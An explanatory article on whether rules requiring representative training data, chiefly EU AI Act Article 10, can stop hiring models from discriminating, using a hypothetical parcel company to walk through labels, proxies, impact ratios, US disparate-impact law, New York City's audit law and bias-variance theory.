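# Can requirements for representative training data prevent discriminatory hiring models?

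## What a hiring model learns from, and what "representative" and "discriminatory" mean

A screening model is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants before a person decides whom to interview. Employers use these models largely because recruiters don't have time to read every application. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) puts the average at more than a hundred candidates per job posting. Many screening models learn their rules from records of earlier applicants or employees, so faults in those records can lead to faulty hiring decisions.

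Lawmakers have responded with rules about training data. The European Union's AI Act, in a passage that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes, requires data, including labels, to be "sufficiently representative". Whether such a rule can stop a screening model from discriminating depends on what "representative" and "discriminating" mean, and on what happens between the training data and the decision.

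### Building a screening model

An imaginary parcel company wants help choosing depot supervisors. Over three years, 800 men and 200 women applied. Recruiters shortlisted some of them, and the company hired 88 men and 12 women.

The company must first decide what the model should predict. It wants to know who will make a good supervisor, but its records don't include that. As stand-ins, it has whether a recruiter shortlisted the applicant, what rating a manager gave each new hire after a year, and how long each hire stayed. The recorded outcome the company picks is called the label. The objective is the broader choice of what the model should predict or maximise, including the label.

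That choice also determines who is in the data. All 1,000 applicants have a shortlisting decision, but only the 100 hires have a rating, and only 12 of them are women. *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, from the think tank Brookings, notes that real employers also decide both who is in the dataset, often through past hiring, and what counts as a good employee. The parcel company wants as many records as it can get, so it chooses the shortlisting decision.

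Features are the facts about each applicant that the model may use, such as years of experience, earlier job titles and particular words in the CV. The company leaves out sex, but much of the information about it remains through proxies. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, from which someone could infer a protected characteristic. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the name on a résumé as an example of a single proxy and a person's browsing history as an example of a combined one. It also measures how strong the proxies in a dataset are by training a second model to guess the protected characteristic from all the other features. When the characteristic is sex, the measure is the probability that the second model ranks a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. A value of one half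 means the model does no better than guessing, and a value of one means the other features reveal sex completely.

Some proxies are also useful predictors, so deleting them removes useful information. Brookings gives the example of lacrosse. People who have played a team sport may on average work better in teams, but lacrosse players tend to be affluent white men.

Training then adjusts the weight on each feature until the scores are as close as possible, on average, to the labels. Nobody writes the rules by hand. If "team leader" appears more often in the CVs of shortlisted applicants, the phrase gains weight, and so does anything else those applicants had in common, for good reasons or bad.

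The company keeps 200 records out of the training and uses them to test how often the model's scores agree with the recruiters' decisions. A single accuracy figure for all applicants can hide errors concentrated in a small group. Brookings points out that a model that is always right about 95 per cent of applicants and always wrong about the other 5 per cent is still 95 per cent accurate. The test labels also come from the same recruiters as the training labels, so high accuracy means that the model agrees with the recruiters, whether or not their decisions were fair.

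Finally, the company chooses a cut-off. It might send everyone who scores above 60 out of 100 to a recruiter. Moving the cut-off changes how many men and how many women pass, even if the data and the model stay the same.

### Four meanings of "representative"

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the word "representative" through more than a century of use and found no single precise meaning. At least four meanings matter for hiring data. The company's file of 1,000 applicants could be called representative if it matches the working population, if it matches the applicant pool, if it contains equal numbers from each group whatever their shares outside the file, or if it contains enough people from each group to learn from.

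Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022) put numbers on the last two in *Representation Bias in Data*. If "equal" means the smaller group is at least 80 per cent the size of the larger, a file of 1,000 people needs at least 445 women. If "enough" means 100 people per group, it needs 100 women. Suppose women make up 40 per cent of the parcel company's regional workforce and 20 per cent of applicants for supervisor jobs. Four possible files then compare as follows.

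| Men and women in the file | Matches workforce (40% women) | Matches applicants (20% women) | Equal numbers | At least 100 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 200 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 600 and 400 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 500 and 500 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 80 and 20 | No | Yes | No | No |

The company's actual file has 800 men and 200 women. No file could meet every standard of representativeness, because the share of women cannot be 20, 40 and 50 per cent at once. The number of people in each group also falls quickly as the groups get narrower. Shahbazi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 20 to 50 people for each minority subgroup. By that rule, if 12 of the 200 women are over fifty, the file has enough women but too few older women.

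Researchers do not agree on which sense of "representative" to use. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish a sample that is a miniature of the population from one that covers its variety, and show that the two aims lead to different samples. They also reviewed 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a large machine-learning conference in 2021, and found that the coverage sense appeared in 66 and the miniature sense in 15. A lawyer who reads "representative" as "in proportion" and an engineer who reads it as "varied" could each approve a dataset that the other would reject.

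For a screening model, the natural reference population is the employer's future applicants, since they are the people it will be used on. A group is underrepresented if its share of the data is smaller than its share of that population. By this standard, the parcel company's data does not underrepresent women, although four in five of its records belong to men. But if the company starts advertising where more women look for work and next year's pool is 35 per cent female, the same data will underrepresent them. And if women stay away because of the company's reputation, data that matches the applicant pool will count as representative despite their absence. Chasalow and Levy call the choice of population crucial and far from obvious. It is harder still when an employer screens CVs with a general-purpose language model, whose training may not have involved the employer's applicants.

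### The case for representative data

The worry behind the legal rules is a sensible one: a model that has seen few members of a group may judge them badly. The arithmetic of training shows why. With 800 men and 200 women, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

average error = 0.8 × (average error on men) + 0.2 × (average error on women).

If 80% of the people in the training data are men, a change that cuts the error on men by two points and raises the error on women by seven still lowers the total error by 0.2 points, so it counts as an improvement. Suppose that a two-year gap in a man's CV usually goes with weak qualifications, that a gap in a woman's CV usually means parental leave and is unrelated to her qualifications, and that the recruiters judged accordingly. A model fitted mostly to men will tend to mark down everyone with a gap. With more women in the data, that mistake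 would add more to the total error, and a model flexible enough to treat the two cases differently could reduce the error by doing so. When the data include very few women, say five, a pattern among them may also be due to chance.

Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment that helps show when missing data matter. Experimenters trained several classifiers to label points on a picture as inside or outside the body of a cat, using random points but deleting those around one ear. The resulting outline ran straight across the gap and left out the ear. In that region the classifiers mislabelled 54 per cent of the cat's points as background, against under 5 per cent overall. When the experimenters instead deleted a patch far from the outline, performance there differed from the rest of the picture by only about 4 per cent. By analogy, leaving people out of hiring data should do most harm where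 the evidence of their ability looks different from everyone else's.

Proportionate sampling does not remove the difficulty. If 5 per cent of a population are pregnant, even a perfect sample of it contains few pregnant people. So the intuition supports having enough people from each group more directly than it supports matching any population's proportions. *Representation Matters* (2021) backs this version of the intuition, treating representation in data as fundamental to models that work for everyone. Brookings adds that accurate prediction across groups needs examples of successful people from varied backgrounds, and that adjusting a finished model cannot supply them.

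### Two kinds of discrimination

One kind of discrimination is treating similar applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and European lawyers call it direct discrimination. Researchers test for it by sending employers applications that are identical except for a detail such as the name. In experiments that Fabris and colleagues review, employers contacted Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white applicants. A screening model that subtracted points for being a woman would also discriminate in this way.

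The other kind of discrimination is a practice that looks neutral but shuts out one group more than another without a good enough reason. It is called disparate impact in American law and indirect discrimination in European law, where an employer can defend the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The American doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, which disproportionately kept out Black workers and had no significant connection with job performance. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such a practice is unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

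According to Brookings, vendors of screening models usually deal with disparate treatment by withholding race and sex from the model. The model can still have a disparate impact, because other inputs can act as proxies for race and sex.

### Measuring the outcome

Suppose the parcel company's model now screens 100 new applicants, 80 men and 20 women, and passes 40 of the men and 6 of the women. The simplest measure is the selection rate:

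selection rate = members of the group who pass ÷ members of the group who apply.

For men it is 40/80, or 50 per cent, and for women 6/20, or 30 per cent. The impact ratio compares the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

Here the ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. The usual threshold in the United States is 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and three other agencies set out this four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). The agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the cause. The EEOC's later guidance on hiring software, *Select Issues* (2023), calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

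Neither figure takes any account of who could do the job. Suppose that 50 of the men and 8 of the women are truly qualified, and that the model passed 35 of those men and 4 of those women. Then

equal opportunity gap = share of qualified men who pass − share of qualified women who pass = 35/50 − 4/8 = 20 percentage points.

Equal opportunity in this technical sense, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard set out, requires a gap of zero. No employer has a list of the truly qualified, so in practice an analyst has to use the labels instead, and any unfairness in the labels enters the measure of fairness.

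The two measures can also disagree. A flawless model would pass exactly the 50 qualified men and the 8 qualified women. Its equal opportunity gap would be zero, but its impact ratio would be 0.64, still well under four-fifths. A model that judges men as before and picks ten women at random would have an impact ratio of 1, but on average it would pass only half of the qualified women, compared with 70 per cent of the qualified men.

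### Why adverse impact is not proof

A low impact ratio opens a legal inquiry but does not decide it. The difference may be due to chance. With only 20 women in the pool, a difference as large as the parcel company's would arise by chance somewhat more than one time in ten, even if the model favoured neither sex. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, chance could practically be ruled out. Under the Guidelines, a large difference based on small numbers may not count as adverse impact, and a smaller difference may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

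Whether a disparity is unlawful also depends on its cause. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery compared the mostly white staff in the better jobs with the mostly non-white staff on the cannery line. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that produced the disparity. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes the test that courts now apply under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate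 impact. The flawless model in the example above might well pass this test, despite its ratio of 0.64.

It is unclear how much of the American framework will last. The Office of Legal Counsel also argued that disparate-impact law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it called the Guidelines unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC has moved to rescind its interpretive part of the Guidelines, with final action targeted for November 2026 and an effective date of January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Disparate-impact liability would outlast the Guidelines because it is in the statute, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) reminded employers.

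### Three sources of unequal outcomes

The parcel company's 30 per cent selection rate for women could have come from the composition of the data, the labels or the objective, and the rate alone does not show which.

If the problem is the training file's composition, the file contained too few women's CVs for the model to assess them accurately, as with the career gaps. Adding more women's CVs with accurate labels should help.

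Label bias occurs when labels are systematically less favourable to one group than the quality they stand for. For example, recruiters may have rejected women whom they would have shortlisted had they been men. The training data then record capable women as unsuitable, and the model reproduces the pattern. Adding another thousand women judged by the same recruiters would add labels with the same bias. Ceccon and colleagues list proxies as a third bias in data, alongside underrepresentation and label bias, but proxies work differently. A feature that reveals sex gains weight in training only if it helps the model match the labels, so it mostly passes on a difference that began elsewhere.

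The objective can disadvantage some groups even when every record is correct. Suppose the company had asked the model to predict how long people stay. Employment dates are hard to get wrong, and the file could include plenty of people from every group. But female, Black, disabled and transgender workers, among others, are more likely to face harassment and discrimination at work, and Fabris and colleagues warn that a model built to maximise tenure may penalise them for their shorter stays. This problem overlaps with label bias, since choosing a label is part of choosing an objective. The difference is that label bias involves a record that misstates what it stands for, such as a manager's rating that undervalues good work, while here the record is true but shows something the employer should not have selected on.

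## The legal texts: what the rules require and how far firms have complied

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative", which most obviously concerns who is in the data. The article also covers labelling and assumptions about what the data measure, so how much the Act could do about the parcel company's 30 per cent selection rate for women depends on how much of the article regulators enforce.

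The Act puts most of its duties on providers, those who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. An employer that uses the system is a deployer. The parcel company would be both, because it built its own model. If it had bought one, the vendor would be the provider. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment.

### Article 10, paragraph by paragraph

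The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force in July 2026, left the main data requirements unchanged. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page shows changes only to paragraphs 1, 5 and 6.

Paragraph 3 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

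That wording suggests that the relevant population is the applicant pool rather than the regional workforce. But paragraph 3 contains no numbers and leaves open whether "sufficiently" means in proportion to the applicants or with enough people from each group for a model to learn from. The parcel company's file would be proportionate, but its 12 women over fifty might be too few to learn from.

The rule covers testing data too. The company kept back 200 records for testing, of which about 40 would be women's. That is the right proportion, but a selection rate of 30 per cent measured on 40 women could be wrong by about 14 percentage points in either direction. A test on so few women could easily miss a real gap or show one that doesn't exist.

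Paragraph 3 also allows a provider to meet the criteria by combining several data sets. The parcel company could borrow women's records from another delivery firm. The combined file might contain plenty of women, but many of their labels would come from the other firm's recruiters, who may have applied different standards.

Under paragraph 4, data must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, to the extent that its purpose requires. The training data for a model built on American CVs, for example, may include no German apprenticeship certificates. In *How Data Quality Determines AI Fairness*, a 2023 study of automated job interviews, Brandner, Mahlow and colleagues argue that training data should reflect how future applicants speak in the regions and occupations concerned. They add that a system trained on data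 from only some industries or levels of experience may be unable to assess people with other backgrounds. A model trained on data about office workers could therefore assess depot supervisors poorly, even if half the office workers were women.

Paragraph 2 contains the longest list of duties, which concern how providers manage their data. It covers design choices, the origin of the data, preparation steps such as annotation and labelling, and whether enough suitable data exist. Point (d) covers assumptions, particularly about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Point (f) requires providers to examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Point (g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and point (h) requires providers to identify gaps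 in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

Point (d) would require the parcel company to state in writing that it is using "shortlisted by a recruiter" as a measure of "likely to make a good supervisor". Point (f) would require it to check whether that measure is equally accurate for men and women. The company could, for example, remove names and other signs of sex from a sample of old CVs, ask experienced depot managers to assess them, and compare their assessments with the recruiters' original decisions.

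Point (f) singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. If recruiters see only the applicants whom the model passes, next year's shortlisting decisions will cover only those people, and the data for retraining the model won't show which of the others were wrongly rejected.

Under paragraph 6, only the testing data must meet these requirements if a system is developed without training a model. This could matter for vendors who build a screening tool by writing instructions for a language model that another company trained. The wording doesn't make clear whether such a tool counts as developed without training. If it does, the vendor is responsible for its test data but not for the text used to train the language model.

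### Whether the rules reach the labels

The sentence in Article 10 that requires representative data doesn't mention labels. The Act's preamble does, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 67*, which applies the same quality criteria to data sets "including the labels". Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding on their own, as *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) explains about another recital in the Act. Recital 67 also warns that biases can be inherent in data sets, "especially when historical data is being used", and that systems can then perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination. The parcel company's three years of shortlisting decisions are historical data of this kind.

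Whether a label contains an error depends on what the provider says it measures. If a recruiter rejected a capable applicant because she was a woman, the entry "not shortlisted" is still true, and it is an error only if the company uses it as a measure of her suitability. A provider could therefore report a file without errors by describing the label as "the recruiter's decision", but would have to defend the recruiters' judgement if it described the same label as "suitability for the job". Whether the rule on errors covers such biased decisions therefore depends largely on how closely regulators examine the assumptions that providers write down under point (d).

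Read narrowly, Article 10 mainly requires the provider to work out who will apply, count how many people from each group are in its data, and add data for underrepresented groups. A fuller reading also requires the provider to examine the labels and the assumptions behind them. The table lists the relevant provisions alongside the three sources of unequal outcomes.

| Source of unequal outcomes | Relevant provisions | What the parcel company would check |
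|---|---|---|
| Who is in the data | 10(3), 10(4), 10(2)(e) and (h) | Whether the file has enough women, including older women, and reflects depot work |
| What the labels record | 10(2)(c), (d), (f) and (g), with Recital 67 | Whether recruiters shortlisted equally able men and women at the same rate |
| What the model predicts | 10(2)(a), (d) and (f), less directly | Whether to predict shortlisting, managers' ratings or length of stay |

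The wording favours the full reading, because points (c), (d) and (f) would add little if counting were enough. Critics of representativeness rules often object that a perfectly balanced dataset can still contain biased labels. That objection is right about the narrow reading but much weaker against the whole of Article 10, which requires providers to look for such bias.

It is harder to say whether Article 10 covers the choice of objective. If the parcel company chose to predict length of stay, a regulator might treat that as a design choice under point (a), or as a source of bias under point (f), since even accurate employment dates can count against people who left jobs because of harassment. But Article 10 is about data sets, and *It's complicated* interprets the duty in point (g) as directed at a system's inputs, although it adds that the measures must go beyond technical ones.

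Even on the full reading, Article 10 sets no limit on how far outcomes may differ between groups. The parcel company could record its assumptions, have managers reassess old CVs, correct the labels it found wrong, and still have an impact ratio of 0.6. It would then be a matter of judgement whether the company had done enough. Ceccon and colleagues treat it as an open question which biases lead to discriminatory models and what evidence would show that a provider has done enough to find and correct them.

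Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, concludes that the Act is best understood as a product-safety law. She argues that it regulates bias as a technical problem and is poorly suited to preventing discrimination in the legal sense, which the EU's existing non-discrimination law still governs. If she is right, a woman rejected by the parcel company's model would still have to bring a claim under that law, and the company's compliance with Article 10 would not decide the case.

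### Sensitive data and Article 4a

Checking whether a group is underrepresented requires some information about who belongs to it. For women this is seldom a problem, since application forms often ask for sex and forenames usually reveal it. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation as "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. Sex and age are not on that list. So the parcel company could count its female applicants under the ordinary data protection rules, but it would need one of the exceptions to record which applicants are Roma or have a disability. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that methods for detecting and correcting bias often involve data about legally protected characteristics.

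The original AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems an exception in Article 10(5). The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and put a broader version in a new Article 4a. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, such providers may "exceptionally" process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10(2)(f) and (g). They must meet six conditions:

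- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
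- The provider's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Under the first condition, the parcel company would have a stronger case for using identifiable ethnicity data to examine its labels than for using them just to count people. It might learn from an anonymous survey that 6 per cent of its applicants belong to an ethnic minority, which would give it a fair estimate of what a proportionate file would look like. But it couldn't tell from the survey whether recruiters turned down capable members of the minority more often, because nobody could match the answers to the CVs and the decisions. Article 4a also refers to the bias duties in points (f) and (g), not to the representativeness rule in paragraph 3, so a provider that wanted sensitive data only to prove that its file was representative would have to argue that this was part of detecting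 bias.

Other conditions may cause trouble. Often a vendor builds the model while the employer holds the applicants' details, so the ban on access by other parties could stop the employer from giving the vendor data on ethnicity. The deletion rule could also force a company to collect the information again if it wants to repeat its check on next year's applicants.

The main change from Article 10(5) is that Article 4a(2) extends the exception, on the same conditions, to employers that use high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer could now use ethnicity data to test a screening model it had bought, if it could show that the test was strictly necessary. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that companies may find it easier to test for discriminatory outcomes in recruitment. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026),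 by the digital rights group EDRi, lists the processing of sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus "weakens or complicates" safeguards. Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that such processing still be allowed only where strictly necessary, and the final text keeps that wording.

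Providers of high-risk systems, including most hiring models, still have to examine their data for bias under Article 10(2), though some summaries could give the impression that this is now optional. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment creates no obligation to detect bias. That sentence comes from paragraph 2 of Article 4a, which covers the extension to deployers and to other systems.

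### A late start and missing standards

None of these duties binds hiring systems yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick, a system already on the market by then will have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030. A vendor that sells a screening model in November 2027 and doesn't substantially modify it may therefore never have to meet Article 10 for private customers.

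So there is no evidence yet of how Article 10 affects hiring outcomes. Researchers who measure its effects will have to separate the systems it covers from the older ones it exempts.

The lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the corresponding part of the law, unless they can prove otherwise. For most providers, a standard will therefore probably determine what "sufficiently representative" means in practice.

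The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard has appeared so far. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and covers how providers organise their compliance work rather than the content of their data.

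Two unfinished standards matter more for hiring data. One is prEN 18284, on data set quality. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*, it will provide metrics and a method for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. A Luxembourg government information sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), still listed it as under development in July. Until it is published, providers have no harmonised method for deciding whether a file like the parcel company's is representative enough.

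The other, prEN 18283, concerns bias. The Commission requested it to support the Act's data requirements, and the drafting committee circulated a working draft in March 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The draft opened for public comment in October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation result is positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If the measure applies to the bias standard, objections raised now may not change the first edition.

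*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the draft would require providers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They would also have to choose and justify a measure of bias for each risk and fix their error tolerances before running any tests. They would record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. Providers would have to test the data and the system's output, but testing its real-world outcomes would only be recommended.

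Whether a system passes can depend on the measure chosen. Napolitano gives an example in which 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified, and 20 of 100 from another. A tool that selects 80 per cent of the qualified people in each group has no equal opportunity gap, but its impact ratio is only 0.4. According to the draft, no system can do best on every measure at once, and the provider chooses which to use.

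Making providers set tolerances in advance usefully stops them from picking whichever measure makes their results look best. But they still have a great deal of influence over what counts as bias. The scope note in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The note also includes bias from the algorithm's design as well as from data, so the standard may cover some choices of objective that Article 10 handles only indirectly.

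Job applicants will see little of this because, as Napolitano points out, the bias profile stays between providers and the authorities. Napolitano adds that most providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will assess their own compliance, and that a provider can even declare that its system is not high-risk. *Standardised bias?*, an article in the journal Internet Policy Review, questions whether standard-setting is a feasible and legitimate way to address fundamental rights. The process of drafting standards is also fairly closed, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request in November for more openness.

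Brandner and colleagues examined what HireVue, Knockri and myInterview, three companies that sell automated interviews, had disclosed publicly before the Act introduced its rules. They could not find out what was in any company's original training data, who had collected it or when. Information about HireVue's test data showed a lack of people over forty and did not mention people with disabilities. myInterview said a "team of diverse psychologists across the world" was involved in labelling but gave no details of their training or backgrounds. Outsiders therefore could not have checked whether the data met the Act's criteria, although the companies may have kept good records privately and Article 10 would not oblige them to publish their data.

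### The American approach

American federal law doesn't require an employer to show that its training data are representative before it uses a screening model. But if the model has an adverse impact, the employer has to justify using it. Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the employer normally does so with a validity study, which provides evidence that the selection procedure predicts or reflects job performance.

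For that defence, the Guidelines call for the people in a study of how well a test predicts job performance to be representative, as far as feasible, of the candidates normally available for the job. They also call for employers to check measures of job performance for anything that would unfairly alter a particular group's scores. These provisions closely resemble the European duties on representativeness and labels, but an American employer needs this evidence if its outcomes look bad, whereas a European provider will need it regardless of outcomes.

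For the parcel company, an impact ratio of 0.6 would trigger an inquiry even if its file contained the right share of women. A badly unbalanced file would not matter under this test if women passed at the same rate as men. An outcome test can therefore detect a problem caused by the composition of the data, the labels or the objective, without anyone having to know which. But it works only after the model has screened real people, it needs enough applicants to rule out chance, and someone has to enforce it.

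The federal government is pulling back from enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give this enforcement low priority, and in an opinion of 9 June 2026 the Justice Department went further and interpreted the law itself narrowly. The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts, and Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991.

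If the EEOC carries out its planned rescission, employers and applicants will lose a shared official standard. Applicants will still be able to sue, as in the pending case against the software company Workday.

Colorado tried to combine the two approaches. Its 2024 act on AI required developers and users of systems that make important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to tell their customers how they had examined their data sources for suitability and possible bias, a requirement similar to Article 10(2). The act was to apply from February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. Even if it had taken effect then, less than six months of evidence would have been available by December.

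### New York City's audit law

The closest evidence on compliance comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The summary gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations of the two. Employers must also tell candidates that they use the tool.

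Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The parcel company could publish its ratio of 0.6, keep using the model and still comply fully, although it might risk a lawsuit under Title VII. The city's rules also let auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Very small groups can therefore go unnoticed in an outcome test, as they can in a training file.

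In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, less than 5 per cent in each case.

The 95 per cent of employers for which no audit was found did not necessarily break the law, which applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does that. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. If a tenth of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, 18 audits would mean that nearly half of those employers had complied. If half of the 391 used one, fewer than one in ten would have complied.

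The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits that the investigators found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most screening tools in New York may have ratios that high, but an employer with a poor result has good reason to drop the tool or conclude that the law doesn't cover it, so the published results are probably better than average.

An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 suggests that the city did little to resolve the uncertainty. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in roughly two years, though complaints would be rare in any case if applicants don't know that software has screened them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential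 cases among the same companies. The staff also made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department.

New York's experience is partly a warning for Europe, because the AI Act also relies on companies to classify their own systems and applicants will have few ways to discover a mistake. But the two laws differ in other respects. New York's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, while a provider that breaches its high-risk duties under the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. European providers will also have to keep their evidence for the authorities rather than post it online, so a search of company websites would not measure compliance with Article 10.

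Even if every employer complied with New York's Local Law 144, its audits couldn't show whether better data lead to fairer hiring. Auditors calculate how often a tool selects people from each group, but the law doesn't require them to examine the training data or ask who assigned the labels. To find out whether the European rule works, researchers would need each screening model's data records, which Article 10 requires, and its selection rates, which New York requires, but neither law makes both public.

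## Statistical theory: which errors better sampling can remove

No public records yet link the training data of screening models to their selection rates, so working out the effect of a rule like Article 10 depends partly on theory. The theory is fairly clear for a model that learns from labelled examples. More examples from a group make the model's estimates for that group more precise, but it still estimates whatever the labels record.

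### What a model learns from unlimited data

Suppose many of the parcel company's past applicants had the same features on their CVs, such as five years' experience and one job as a team leader, and recruiters shortlisted 60 per cent of them. If the label is 1 for "shortlisted" and 0 for "rejected", the score that minimises the average squared error for these people is 0.6. A flexible model with enough records therefore approaches

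score = average label among people with the same features.

With few records, the model's score may be far from this average, and extra records bring it closer. But the average itself depends on what the recruiters did and which features the model can see. *Representation Matters*, which argues for including every group, assumes that the task is well specified and that the data measure performance meaningfully for all groups. It adds that when a model fails some people because of how the data measure things, collecting more data is unlikely to be enough.

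### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's expected error on each group into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because people with identical features have different labels. Statistical bias, which has nothing to do with prejudice, is the error of a model that can't fit the real pattern, for example because it applies one rule where two groups need different ones. Variance is the error that comes from who happened to be in the training data. If another 200 women had applied to the parcel company, its model would have been slightly different.

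For squared error the parts simply add up:

group's error = noise + statistical bias + variance.

The gap between two groups is then the sum of the gaps in each part. The invented figures below show what happens if the company collects four times as many women's records, assuming that the variance for women falls to a quarter of its original value and nothing else changes.

| Part of the error | Men | Women | Gap | Gap with four times as many women |
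|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Statistical bias | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The extra records remove the gap in variance but not the gaps in statistical bias or noise. A more flexible model could reduce the statistical bias, and the company could reduce the noise by finding out more about each applicant. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors across them only if it gets more information or does worse than it could for at least one group.

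They also tested the idea on American census records, using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. When the researchers increased the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records, this gap shrank by 40 per cent. The added records came from the same source and had the same mix of men and women, so the improvement came from the amount of data and not from a more representative mix. The researchers estimated that even unlimited data of this kind would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points.

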